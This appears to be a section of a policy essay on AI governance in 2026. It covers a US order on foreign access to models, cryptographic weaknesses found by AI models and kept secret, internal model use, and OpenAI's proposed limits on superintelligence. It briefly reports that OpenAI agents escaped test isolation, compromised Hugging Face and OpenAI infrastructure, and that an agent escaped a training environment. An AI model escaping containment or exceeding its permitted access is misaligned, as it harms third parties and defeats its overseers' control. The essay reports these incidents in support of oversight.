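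Anthropic said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. It had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. But in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it also said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

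Even a clear statute would leave out many of the people affected, because nobody the order was meant to exclude could vote in American elections. Access also did not protect Anthropic's customers, who lost both models overnight without a hearing, whatever their nationality.

### The withheld weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

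The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect new federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

The case for this secrecy is strong. A software maker can often fix a flaw with an update, but these weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations have to replace the cryptography itself. Publishing an attack before then could expose bank records or private messages. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it described how Claude had helped find attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms. Those attacks affected no system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

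Secrecy also caused problems. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but the same day it and two other federal bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the mixed messages confused even cybersecurity experts and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) described an "information vacuum" that people online filled with fears that banks would be exposed within days.

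The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two laboratories and the officials they consult. Wider access would be a poor remedy, since it would give attackers the same knowledge. It would be better to have someone independent check what the companies and officials are keeping secret, and for how long. Legislatures already have committees that examine secret intelligence programmes. A similar committee, with its own cryptographers, could ask whether the danger still justified the secrecy.

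Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, relied on something weaker, a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord. Caputo and colleagues reported that he said the companies had to act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

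### Models at work inside the companies

The researchers who found the cryptographic weaknesses could make a discovery that mattered to everyone online without releasing a model. Developers also use models to build the next ones. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress within a few years. They thought such systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028.

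Keeping a model inside a company prevents outsiders from misusing it, but internal tests can still affect them. Most products go through private testing, and a carmaker doesn't need the public's approval to drive a prototype round its own track. The break-in at Hugging Face, however, happened during one of OpenAI's internal tests, in which Hugging Face had no part. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, but they got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

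Users have even less influence over how a developer uses its models internally than over its released products. They cannot rate the answers of a model they have never seen, and if they cancel their subscriptions, they are rejecting a different product. They also learn less from a wide release when the developer has already been using the model internally. If a developer spends six months using a model to design its successor before releasing the model, it may have finished the successor by the time the public learns what the first model can do.

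Companies have started to set limits on themselves, and each decides when its own pause ends. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a training environment. In late November, Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. That wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has suggested for a legal waiting period, perhaps because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals.

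A law that required approval only at release would come too late to govern this work. Government evaluators inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, could monitor it as it happened. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, since it wants federal evaluators to prioritize monitoring progress towards AI that can improve itself.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of control, limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

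According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI argues for limits because even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gave each word that came next a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity would be 10, and a better predictor would score lower. Pachocki, who proposed the measure, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some gains in reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

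Even a perfect measure would not settle where to put a limit, because people who agree on every measurement could still disagree about how to weigh cures that a limit might delay against a risk of losing control. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman left this decision to society. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that did not. Faisal adds that they did not mention government involvement.

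OpenAI's other documents partly fill the gap. In its policy paper on cyber defence, OpenAI calls for both collective action by the laboratories and government intervention, and promises detailed proposals on pace. Altman and Pachocki propose an international organisation that could slow development. It could enforce limits if governments created it and gave it the necessary powers. An agreement among the laboratories alone would bind only those that signed it, and they could loosen the limits whenever they all wanted to go faster.

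Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, describes the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too dismissive, because OpenAI has publicly accepted that it might have to stop, and shared rules would protect a cautious developer from losing ground to a reckless one. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company has kept to a limit until someone specifies one.

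The public's role is just as undefined. In 2023 OpenAI said that people around the world should democratically decide the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Altman and Brockman again called for society to decide, without proposing a mechanism.

Iterative deployment cannot supply a limit on how capable AI may become, because such a limit concerns systems that nobody has used. If people had to try an AI before deciding whether it was too capable, a company would have to build it first. Ordinary people can still judge such questions, as Cambridge residents did with genetic experiments. A panel on superintelligence would need access to the developers' evidence and a government willing to enforce the panel's decision.
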